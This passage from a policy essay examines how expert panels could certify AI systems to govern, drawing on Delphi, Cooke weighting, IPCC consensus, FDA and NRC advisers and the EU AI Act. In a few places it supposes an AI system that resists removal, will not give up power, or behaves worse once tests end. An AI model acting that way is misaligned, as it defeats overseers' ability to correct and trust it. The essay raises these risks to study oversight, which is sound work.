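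Secret votes don't remove every effect of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at split votes on one FDA device panel between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. If later members simply followed earlier ones, we would expect the opposite, but the study left out unanimous votes, where successful herding would show up. Early speakers may also set the terms of a discussion and persuade most of the other members. A certifying panel can deal with both problems with little effort by collecting written probabilities before the discussion, drawing lots for the speaking order and voting simultaneously at the end.

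### Delphi

In the Delphi method, each member privately gives an estimate and explains it. A facilitator then sends everyone the range of estimates and the reasons, without names, and each member may revise her answer. The panel repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing, and the facilitator usually reports the final median.

If the benefits panel worked this way, the member who gave 0.40 would write that the system treats a missing medical record as grounds for refusal. The four who gave 0.91 or more would have to consider that objection without knowing whether it came from the most eminent member or the youngest. They might ask for a new test and lower their figures without anyone seeing who had changed their mind.

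But the three doubters might also raise their figures because they don't like being outliers, and an outsider who saw only the final figures couldn't tell which had happened. The panel should therefore publish the first-round figures as well as the last, with the reasons members gave for changing them.

Researchers already use the Delphi method to study AI's future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) mentions a review of 13 such studies from the decade to 2024, and a newer version of the method in which generative AI helps the experts reach consensus. Using generative AI this way to save time would be risky on a certifying panel. If an AI model summarised the arguments and left out the one about missing records, all seven members would miss it.

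Delphi also can't make up for a narrow choice of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study with 272 participants, far more than any certifying panel would have. Of the 211 who gave a region, 167 were in North America or Europe and two were in Africa. Something that most Western researchers overlook could easily go unnoticed in every round.

### Cooke's weights

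Majority votes, averages and Delphi medians treat the members as equally reliable. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the experts don't.

Suppose there are 20 questions. For each one, a member gives a low figure, which she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure, and a high figure, which she thinks it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about one of the 20 true values will fall below her low figure, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above. The analyst compares the share of answers in each of the four groups (s) with the expected share (p) by calculating

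2 × 20 × Σ s × ln(s / p)

and converts the result into a calibration score, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. A member whose true values fall 1, 10, 7 and 2 into the four groups scores about 0.71. An overconfident member whose ranges are too narrow, with 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006.

Cooke also gives higher scores for narrower ranges, because an expert who always answers "between 0 and 100%" is never wrong but tells the panel nothing useful. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores. Even if the overconfident member scored twice as high for narrowness, her colleague would get about 60 times her weight. The analyst then averages the members' answers to the real question using these weights.

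Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate on these questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), they found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of the same studies.

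That result overstates the method's performance, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to judge the outcome. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting on that test in 26 of the 33 studies, mainly because it gave narrower ranges, but its calibration was somewhat worse. That is a good record for forecasting quantities such as how far a volcanic ash cloud will spread. It is less reassuring for a certifier who treats false certification as nine times as bad as wrongful refusal, because she should be especially worried about overconfidence.

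The weights can also undo a panel's balance. If a statistician scores 60 times as high as the tribunal judge and the claimants' adviser, her judgement more or less determines the verdict.

### Test questions for fitness

Good test questions are easy to find for the benefits system. While the system decides appeals in secret alongside the officials, each member could predict how many of next month's decisions the judges will reject and how often rewording a letter will change the result. The answers would be known within weeks. The panel's staff could also hide faults in some copies of the system and ask members to estimate each copy's failure rate.

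A panel runs out of ways to check its members' accuracy as the office becomes more powerful, because no expert has a record of predicting whether an AI system would accept removal, and a question about acceptable aims has no answer to check. The panel might instead ask its members to forecast AI progress, which at least produces clear results.

AI experts disagree widely in such forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, surveyed 339 experts and found that disagreement between them accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. Asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. AI seems to have solved one in September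 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Most of them clearly underestimated the speed of AI progress on other questions. Their median forecast was that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in a later survey expected a score of 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030, and that a model reached it soon after the survey closed in December 2025.

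Murphy and colleagues recruited computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found only small differences between their forecasts. The groups largely shared the same error, so mixing them would not have cancelled it out, though mixing disciplines may still bring useful knowledge to a panel.

Some groups made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most with only a few years' experience in AI. They predicted that the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 would be 40%, and it was 40.7%. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure. A few forecasters have instead overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace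 in their own scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. A scoring rule like Cooke's could give some of the junior people in Epoch AI's study more weight than a prize-winning professor, which might well improve a panel's answers to questions about next year's test scores.

Pooling the members' judgements would help much less with the question of removal. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the first 38 outcomes with the predictions. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so pooling cancelled many scattered errors, but it couldn't cancel the errors people shared. On four tests of AI progress,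 the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of only 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

Participants in the tournament also estimated the risk of catastrophes later in the century. Their accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about these long-term risks. A panel could identify its best short-term forecasters, give them all the weight, and still have no good reason to trust their opinion on whether an AI system would one day refuse to step down.

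## Consensus rules and the treatment of dissent

Under a consensus rule, a panel keeps talking until it finds a statement that no member rejects, instead of voting or averaging. It reports only what all its members accept, though they don't have to be equally sure. Seven people whose estimates for the benefits system run from 0.40 to 0.93 could all accept the sentence "The system decides most appeals well but has difficulty with missing records," but Parliament would still not know whether to use the system.

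Panels have good reasons to seek consensus. A majority can outvote an objection without answering it, but under a consensus rule it has to answer the objection or change the text. Consensus also gives people who can't judge the evidence themselves one answer instead of two. The IPCC goes further and seeks agreement from governments, which then find it harder to reject its findings in climate negotiations.

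### How governments approve a summary

Governments first approve an outline for each IPCC report. Scientists write a first draft, and other experts normally have eight weeks to comment on it. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft. In its procedures, the IPCC (2013) tells authors to identify competing views that have significant scientific support. It later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

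Governments "accept" the full report as comprehensive, objective and balanced without negotiating every line. They do negotiate every line of the short Summary for Policymakers, usually over a week. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes what happens when a delegate objects to a sentence. The scientists on the podium suggest new wording. If that fails, the chair can send the objectors to a huddle at the back of the room, or to a separate meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. The sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it.

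Governments can't easily put something in an IPCC summary that its authors think is false, because changing a sentence without their consent would expose the panel to severe criticism. But governments can agree to delete a sentence, and in 2014 they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" when the authors threatened to resign.

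The rules also allow open disagreement. In its principles, the IPCC (2013) asks governments to make every effort to reach consensus and, if they fail, to explain their differences and record them on request. Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*, gives an example from 2007. The summary said nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at certain carbon prices, and a footnote recorded that Austria could not agree. Governments seldom use this option, partly because they don't like being named in the summary.

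Negotiating every line takes time. In March 2023, governments approved a 36-page IPCC summary more than 48 hours late (Bose and Bomzan, 2023, *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval*). Governments have also disagreed since 2024 about when to publish the next reports. Some want all three main reports in time for a UN review of climate action in 2028. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least one to come later. Supporters of the slower timetable say that developing countries need more time to review the drafts, according to Carbon Brief.

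On 4 December 2026 the governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off deciding the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that the governments needed to decide by the end of 2026 for the reports to be ready in time. So the countries that wanted a delay have probably got one without persuading anybody. A certifying panel could have the same problem unless its charge specifies what happens when members can't agree. The benefits panel's charge does this by requiring the panel to refuse if it cannot judge whether the probability is high enough.

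### Likely, very likely and high confidence

IPCC authors also have to agree on how sure they are. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them two scales, likelihood and confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

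A certifying panel would have to use these words carefully. If it found the benefits system "likely" to stay within its limits, the word could mean a probability of 70%, which would fail Parliament's 90% threshold, or 95%, which would pass. "High confidence" would not help either, because the guidance warns against reading confidence as a probability. The wording can also become absurd, and Skea mocks a 2014 report for describing some emissions pledges as "not consistent with" pathways "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

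The guidance also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own assessments before the discussion starts and encourages them to report unlikely outcomes that would do great harm. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither requires anyone to publish the individual assessments.

### Dissent at the National Academies

Committees at the US National Academies also aim for consensus and deliberate in private. A member who still disagrees at the end can write a dissent, which the Academies print with the report. Dissents are unusual, but some concern a report's most important numbers.

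A 2002 report on fuel-economy standards found that smaller, lighter cars had probably led to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra road deaths in the United States in 1993. Two committee members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the evidence was too weak to support this estimate, so anyone who wanted to use it could read their reasons for doubting it.

In 1980 another committee estimated the cancer risk from low doses of radiation. Its chairman, Edward Radford, dissented because he thought the estimates were too low, and the physicist Harald Rossi dissented because he thought they were too high. Without their statements, readers might have thought that every member believed the compromise figure.

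### The ice missing from a forecast

In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out rapid changes in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because scientists did not understand them well enough to predict them. The summary stated this and added that larger rises were possible. But the IPCC's previous range, published in 2001, reached 88 centimetres, so someone who compared only the numbers could easily have concluded that the danger had shrunk.

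Later that year Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticised the IPCC's emphasis on agreement in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that policymakers fix on numerical estimates of the expected outcome, while consensus may exclude or play down more extreme possibilities. In their view, the basic science was already credible, so governments now needed to know more about the uncertainties. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) thought his colleagues were too reticent about the ice sheets and wrote, "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters."

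Other scientists disagreed in a letter to Science, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), which accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had not hidden the omission, and leaving out a number is reasonable when nobody has a good one. But it could have asked ice specialists for their individual estimates and published the spread. The estimates in the next report were about 60% higher, according to Skeptical Science's *Vision Prize*.

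Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found in *Climate change prediction* that scientists had underestimated several important features of global warming, particularly in the IPCC's reports on physical science, and that overestimates were less common. They call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and suggest that it comes partly from scientific norms such as restraint and moderation. If so, abolishing the consensus rule would not entirely eliminate the tendency.

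*Discerning Experts* (2019), a book by Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others, examines how scientists assessed acid rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet. The scientists felt pressure to present a united view, because they thought policymakers would otherwise ignore them. They sometimes left out questions they couldn't agree on. The book is useful evidence from inside the process, but it doesn't independently confirm the earlier criticisms, because Oppenheimer co-wrote all three works.

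### Agreement that comes too late or hides too much

From 1977 to 2013 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, held conferences as a quicker way of reaching consensus on disputed treatments. At each one, a panel of people who had not taken sides listened to specialists in public for about two days, then wrote a statement, often working through the night.

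The philosopher Miriam Solomon studied medical consensus conferences and concluded that they seldom resolved a scientific controversy, because most took place after the specialists had already agreed. In 1994, for example, a panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with Helicobacter pylori, a treatment most researchers already accepted. The conference could still help by telling ordinary doctors about the treatment. But Solomon's findings give little reason to expect that a few days of discussion will produce agreement on whether an AI system is fit to govern.

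When a conference did take up an active dispute, politicians could reject its verdict. In January 1997 an NIH panel declined to recommend routine mammograms for all women in their forties. Two members wrote a minority report in favour of screening, and the US Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution supporting it. Within about two months the government's cancer institute was recommending a mammogram every one or two years. The minority report may have made it easier to reject the panel's verdict, although senators who wanted to support screening had little need for it.

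John Beatty, another philosopher, is more worried about disagreements that the public never sees. In a 2006 article he described a National Academy of Sciences committee that reported in 1956 on the genetic dangers of radiation. Its members disagreed widely about how much harm a given dose would do, but still made joint recommendations. Beatty argued that experts can agree to let a statement stand as the group's position without believing it individually, and that the public mistakes the statement for a shared belief.

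De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, discuss Beatty's later work with Alfred Moore. Beatty and Moore warn that experts may agree prematurely in order to protect their group's authority. They don't think that authority requires unanimity. They would rather see evidence that dissenting members got a fair hearing and accept the majority's position as the group's.

Honest experts can disagree even when they have the same data. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment in which 29 teams of researchers analysed one set of records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. A single joint report could have hidden how much the answer depended on the choice of method.

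### Would consensus favour refusal or approval?

On an AI panel, pressure to agree could push in either direction. If the members have to agree that a system is fit, the cautious ones have the advantage, because they can keep it out of office by holding out. Scientists who prefer restraint might also avoid a step as dramatic as approving the first AI to run a ministry. They would know that newspapers would name them if the system failed, but that few people would hear about a good system they had wrongly refused.

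This could change once certificates became routine. On a panel that had already approved 50 systems, a member who wanted to refuse the next would be the one causing conflict.

Requiring members to agree on each danger before mentioning it favours certification. Suppose they all accept, from ordinary testing, that the benefits system has a 94% chance of staying within its limits. Some also fear that it will behave worse once the tests are over, but their estimates of that risk run from 1% to 20%. A panel that leaves the risk out because it can't agree on a number reports 0.94 and issues the certificate. If it used 8%, the result would be 0.94 × 0.92 ≈ 0.86, and it would have to refuse, as it would with any figure above about 4%.

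Leaving out dangers is probably the more serious problem, because outsiders can't see it. A developer will complain loudly about a refusal, but people outside the panel may not know that its report omitted a danger three members had worried about.

### The case for speaking with one voice

When a panel is divided, its opponents can quote the disagreement. De Pryck and Hulme point out that many of the IPCC's critics assume, as its defenders do, that science done properly leads everyone to the same conclusion. On that view, a single dissenter is enough to discredit a report.

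Agreement can also provide information that a vote does not. In 1995 the IPCC said that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. In its sixth assessment, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal", and governments that depend on oil sales approved that wording. A sceptical reader could reasonably learn more from their approval than from another vote among climate scientists.

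In a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, published in 2014, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent reduced public support for environmental policy. An interest group that wants to stop a regulation may therefore need only a few sceptical scientists.

A larger experiment, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024, tested messages about scientific agreement on 10,527 people in 27 countries. Some participants read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Others also read that 88% agree it is a crisis, and a control group read neither message. The first message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to put a typical reader above about 68% of the control group. It changed their own beliefs about climate change much less, by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations,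 and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the message about a crisis had no further effect.

These results suggest that a unanimous panel could easily convince people that experts think an AI system is fit without making them want it in office. They also suggest that dissent would be less harmful here than in climate policy, because doubts about an AI's fitness would weaken support for giving it power, whereas doubts about climate science weaken support for a precaution. Dissent is still a risk when the panel refuses a certificate, because the developer could publicise the one member who wanted to approve its system.

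### Minority reports

Zeynep Pamuk wants advisory committees to publish minority opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. In *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, an interview with Levie, she argues that this would reveal the uncertainty and value judgements behind a committee's advice. Her example is the British model that predicted 500,000 COVID-19 deaths. Public-health researchers often accept a higher risk of false alarms to act early, while clinical researchers want stronger proof before intervening. The model could therefore justify a lockdown by the public-health standard but not by the clinical one.

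A minority report would help most when panel members agree on the evidence but disagree about how bad each kind of error would be. If each member has to state how likely she thinks it is that the AI is fit to govern, and how she weighs certifying an unfit system against rejecting a fit one, a minister can see when a split vote comes from different weightings of those errors, which Parliament should have settled.

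The Supreme Court's history supports both sides of the argument. In 1896 Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only member to object to racially segregated railway carriages. His dissent had no legal force, but it gave later opponents of segregation an argument to build on. When the court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, Chief Justice Earl Warren worked hard to make the decision unanimous because he expected fierce resistance.

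Levie objects that minority reports could lend legitimacy to extreme views. Pamuk replies, according to Issues in Science and Technology, that more people may believe false claims if there is no respectable public platform where others can expose them. That is plausible when there are many critics and somebody answers them well. On a panel of seven, the greater risk is that a minister appoints one member to write the dissent the minister wants to quote. The majority should therefore be able to reply in the same document.

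### Can AI researchers agree?

In his October 2025 proposal, Bommasani defines scientific consensus as general agreement among experts based on rigorous, accumulated evidence. He wants the NeurIPS conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, to try to build such consensus for AI policy. A working group could meet throughout the year, and the conference could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence. It could also hold debates and survey researchers before and after them.

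He suggests starting with two fairly technical questions: which tests of AI systems deserve trust, and how governments should choose the thresholds at which rules apply. One common threshold is the amount of computing power used in training. Some researchers think this works if governments apply it well, others consider it a poor measure of risk, and a third group would use it only alongside other measures.

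Bommasani thinks AI researchers with opposing views can still agree on the need for better measurements and on how to reduce their uncertainty. In response to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, he says that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC's long effort.

The comparison with climate science is only partly encouraging, because climate scientists had decades to study one planet, while AI researchers may have only a few months to study a model before a new one replaces it. De Pryck and Hulme describe the philosopher Boaz Miller's test for when consensus is a sign of knowledge. The experts should share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence should support the same conclusion, and the people who agree should come from varied backgrounds. AI safety does badly on the first condition. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the EU's code of practice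 asks companies to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but researchers have not agreed on what those are.

Bommasani also concedes that consensus can play down extreme risks, and that AI experts disagree most about these risks. A consensus report might therefore contain firm conclusions about benchmark scores but little about whether a system would give up power.

His most useful suggestion for a certifier is that opponents can agree on a procedure before they agree on an answer. A panelist who trusts the benefits system and one who doesn't could decide together, before the trial, what result would change each of their minds. If they can't name such a result, Parliament should know that before it pays for the trial.

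### Rules for a certifying panel

A legislature could require a unanimous vote to certify a system. This would make false certification less likely, but it would also block many fit systems. If each of seven members independently recognises a fit system 90% of the time, the panel would certify only about 48% of fit systems. One member with a grudge or a job offer from a rival could stop a certificate, and an honest member who held out would face great pressure from the other six. Like a supermajority rule, unanimity would count the harm of false certification twice.

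A milder rule would let any member force the panel to publish her reasons for dissenting. She couldn't block the certificate, so her colleagues would gain much less by pressuring her to give in. The IPCC has a weaker version of this rule. Its lead authors must record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus, but they decide which views are valid. On a certifying panel, the dissenter should decide which of her views to publish, within a page limit.

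If nobody on the panel has thought of a problem, published reasons may come too late. A legislature could look for problems earlier by paying a separate team to argue against certification. For about four centuries the Catholic Church had an official, popularly called the devil's advocate, who argued against making someone a saint. Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the role in 1983. He canonised 482 people during his papacy, compared with 98 under his twentieth-century predecessors. He also required fewer miracles, so the weaker role explains at most part of the increase.

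An assigned critic can become a formality. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that people who really disagree improve a group's thinking more than people who are only acting as critics. The opposing team should therefore consist of real sceptics, with their own budget and full access to the system. They would have to submit their case before the panelists wrote down their probabilities, because the panelists would find it harder to change their minds afterwards.

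For the benefits system, Parliament could combine the opposing team with the right to publish reasons, and leave the verdict to whatever pooling rule it had already chosen. Unanimity makes more sense for a system that nobody could later remove, because the members' probabilities would be little better than guesses and one informed objection might be the last chance to stop a mistake.

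## The legal force of a verdict

A minister who dislikes the benefits panel's verdict can switch the system on anyway if the verdict is advisory, but would break the law by doing so if it is binding. Legislatures also use two arrangements in between. They can forbid a decision until experts have reported, whatever the report says, or let a warning from experts start an official investigation.

### How often the FDA follows its advisers

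The FDA's drug committees only advise, but the agency usually follows their recommendations. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 committee meetings held from 2010 to 2021. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that got a favourable vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 that got an unfavourable one (33%).

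In practice, a no vote usually means a long delay, and often the drug is never approved. One year after the vote, the FDA had approved only 8 of the 66 drugs that committees had opposed. Among drugs it did approve, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a yes and 700 days after a no. Many of the 20 approvals that followed a no came years after the vote, when the company may have had new evidence, so saying that the agency overrules one negative vote in three overstates how often it overrules its committees.

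In some of the approvals, the FDA did overrule its advisers. Committees voted to delay two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results came in, but the FDA approved both without waiting for them. Even when there was new evidence, the agency seldom called the committee back. It asked for a second vote on only eight drugs. Committees had opposed six of these the first time, but they supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

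A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the advisers have much influence. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise a committee in a way that favours the decision it wants. The agency can also consult committees less often. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021, and the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a later review, takes these findings as a sign that the FDA uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids reconvening them before a controversial reversal. That may be right, but the staff time that meetings require could also explain the decline, and an agency's motives can't be inferred from vote counts.

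A minister with an advisory AI panel could do the same. If her department wanted to use 100 AI systems, she could send the panel only the ten she was surest of and follow its advice on every one. She could then truthfully tell Parliament that she had never overruled her experts, although the panel had not seen the other 90.

### The approval of aducanumab

The best-known case of the FDA rejecting its advisers' view is its approval in June 2021 of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed to be failing. A later analysis suggested it had slowed patients' decline in one trial but not the other. Ten of the 11 committee members voted against the drug, and several resigned after the approval, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory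 Committee*. One of those who resigned, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, said it might be "the worst approval decision that the FDA has made that I can remember". He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

The FDA did not claim that the committee had misread the trials. It used a different procedure, accelerated approval, which lets it rely on an indirect sign that a drug will probably help. Here, the sign was that aducanumab cleared clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Relying on that sign was defensible, since later drugs that clear amyloid did slow the disease slightly in trials. But the agency had asked the committee to vote on a different question, not on whether clearing amyloid was enough.

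If the panel found that the benefits system wrongly refused too many claimants, a minister could still approve it on a new ground, such as that it cut the waiting time from a year to a week. Parliament could prevent this, even if the panel were only advisory, by requiring her to refer any new ground for approval to the panel before relying on it.

The committee's opposition still had consequences. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, decided in 2022 to pay for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Doctors, hospitals and insurers could decline a product that the regulator had allowed, and many had read what the advisers said. An AI system that decides benefit appeals has no independent buyers who could refuse it, so a minister's decision to overrule the panel would apply to every claimant unless claimants could choose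 a human official.

### A report the law requires

Congress gave its reactor experts a stronger position than the FDA's advisers have. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has an Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards made up of outside specialists. The Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review applications to build or operate a reactor. The NRC can disagree with the committee's report but, unlike the FDA, it can't avoid an unwelcome answer by skipping the review.

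Over the decades, the NRC's own regulations gave the committee more work than the Act required. It reviewed applications to extend the licences of existing plants, and every three years it reviewed the NRC's safety research. It could also start its own studies, and if it proposed a new rule, the NRC had to respond within 90 days. In an article for investors, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, Gayed (2026) says the committee had become a second regulator that rechecked the work of the NRC's full-time staff.

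In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum its legal duties require. According to the White House text, the committee's reviews of permits and licences should focus on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule to carry out the order. The rule ends the automatic review of licence renewals, 85 of which are coming up, and stops the committee from starting general studies without the NRC's approval. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

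The NRC had earlier listed the rule under a blunter title, "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions", in its *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. When the NRC announced the final rule, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the reform would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also spoke well of the reform, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

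There is a reasonable case for dropping a second check on plants that have run safely for forty years, though it would save little labour. Gayed reports that the NRC estimates each renewal will take 87.5 fewer hours of review. For all 85 renewals that comes to about 7,400 hours, or less than four years of one person's full-time work. The more important benefit would be speed, if Gayed is right that each round with the committee added months. The added risk is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often the committee would have found something the staff had missed.

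The order could remove only the duties that regulations had added. The reviews Congress had written into the Act remained, and only Congress can end them. If Parliament wants an AI panel to report before certain decisions, it should therefore list those decisions in the statute. For the benefits system, the list might include the first appointment, any extension to another kind of benefit and any replacement of the underlying model.

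A test of novelty would be a poor substitute for such a list. Engineers can tell fairly well when a reactor design is new, but a software update that looks routine to an AI developer may change the system's behavior in unexpected ways. The official who decides whether the update is "truly novel" may also be the one who wants it installed quickly.

### An alert that starts an investigation

The European Union gives its AI panel a different kind of power. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The members adopt an alert by simple majority (31 votes if all 60 take part) and must set out the facts and their reasons.

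The Commission may then investigate by demanding documents and testing the model. It can require the company to reduce the risk and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it taken off the market. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel can't impose any of these measures itself.

Experts need much less evidence to raise an alarm than to issue a certificate. Both thresholds depend on how bad each possible mistake would be, but with an alarm the worse mistake is to do nothing. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as a needless investigation, the panel should raise an alarm whenever it thinks the probability of a serious risk is above 1%.

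A majority vote works poorly with such a low threshold. Suppose 25 of the 60 members put the risk at 5% and the other 35 put it at 0.5%. The average is about 2.4%, more than twice the threshold, but the alert fails because 35 members consider the risk too small. The 25 could still ask the Commission to demand information from the company, since that request needs only 20 members.

The majority rule still has some merit. The Commission has limited staff and might stop reading alerts if a handful of anxious members sent them every week, but it would be embarrassing to ignore an alert backed by 31 votes.

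The Commission could still ignore an alert, because the Act says that it "may" use its powers. A legislature that copied the arrangement could require a published answer within a fixed time, as the NRC's regulations did for the reactor committee's proposals. For the benefits system, an alert would be most useful after the appointment, when members might notice a problem that no test had revealed. It would not keep a bad system from taking office, and it would come too late if nobody could remove the system.

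### Ratings that insurers must obey

The US Preventive Services Task Force comes closest to a scientific panel with binding power. Its 16 volunteers, including researchers and practising doctors, review the evidence on services such as cancer screening and grade each service. An A means high certainty of substantial net benefit, and a B means at least moderate certainty of moderate net benefit. Lower grades go to services with little or no net benefit, and an I means the evidence is insufficient.

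Until 2010 these grades were only advice. The Affordable Care Act then required most health insurers to cover every service with an A or a B at no charge to the patient. More than 40 services now have one of those grades. Congress attached this legal consequence to whatever the experts would decide, without voting on most of the services individually. It also said that the members and their recommendations should be "independent" and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

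Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness company with about 70 employees, objected to paying for some of the services and sued along with others. They argued that people who can impose duties on insurers across the country are principal officers of the United States. Under the Constitution, the president must nominate such officers and the Senate must confirm them, but the health secretary had appointed the members of the task force. Two lower courts agreed with Braidwood. In June 2025, the Supreme Court reversed them by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.*

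The majority held that the members are inferior officers, whom a department head may appoint, because the health secretary supervises them. He can dismiss any of them at will and can stop a rating from taking effect. The law requires at least a year to pass before insurers have to pay, and during that time he can block the rating directly, or ask the members to withdraw it and replace those who refuse.

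The lower court had thought that members could not be independent and also answer to a politician. The Supreme Court read "independent" more narrowly, to mean mainly that members must not be unduly influenced by the universities, hospitals and professional associations they belong to. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in his dissent that the ruling had turned "an independent body that reports directly to the president" into one under the secretary's control (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025).

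Patients kept their free screenings, and the task force can still bind insurers, but only as long as the secretary lets it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the secretary who won the case, had dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine committee less than three weeks before the ruling. In July 2025 his department postponed the task force's next meeting.

### Can a panel be both independent and binding?

After *Braidwood*, an American AI panel modelled on the task force could issue certificates with legal effect, but the cabinet secretary in charge could dismiss its members. If a panel of seven voted 4 to 3 against a system, the secretary could reverse the result by replacing one opponent with a supporter. The members would know this before they voted, and the Court quoted an earlier case on the "here-and-now subservience" that comes from wanting to keep one's post.

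The secretary's two powers would have different effects on an AI panel, although the Court treated both as supporting the same conclusion. The power to block a verdict is fairly harmless and may be useful. If the panel certifies a system and the minister refuses to appoint it, officials carry on deciding appeals, and someone accountable to the public has made the final decision. The power to dismiss members is much more dangerous because the minister could use it to get a certificate the panel would not otherwise have given.

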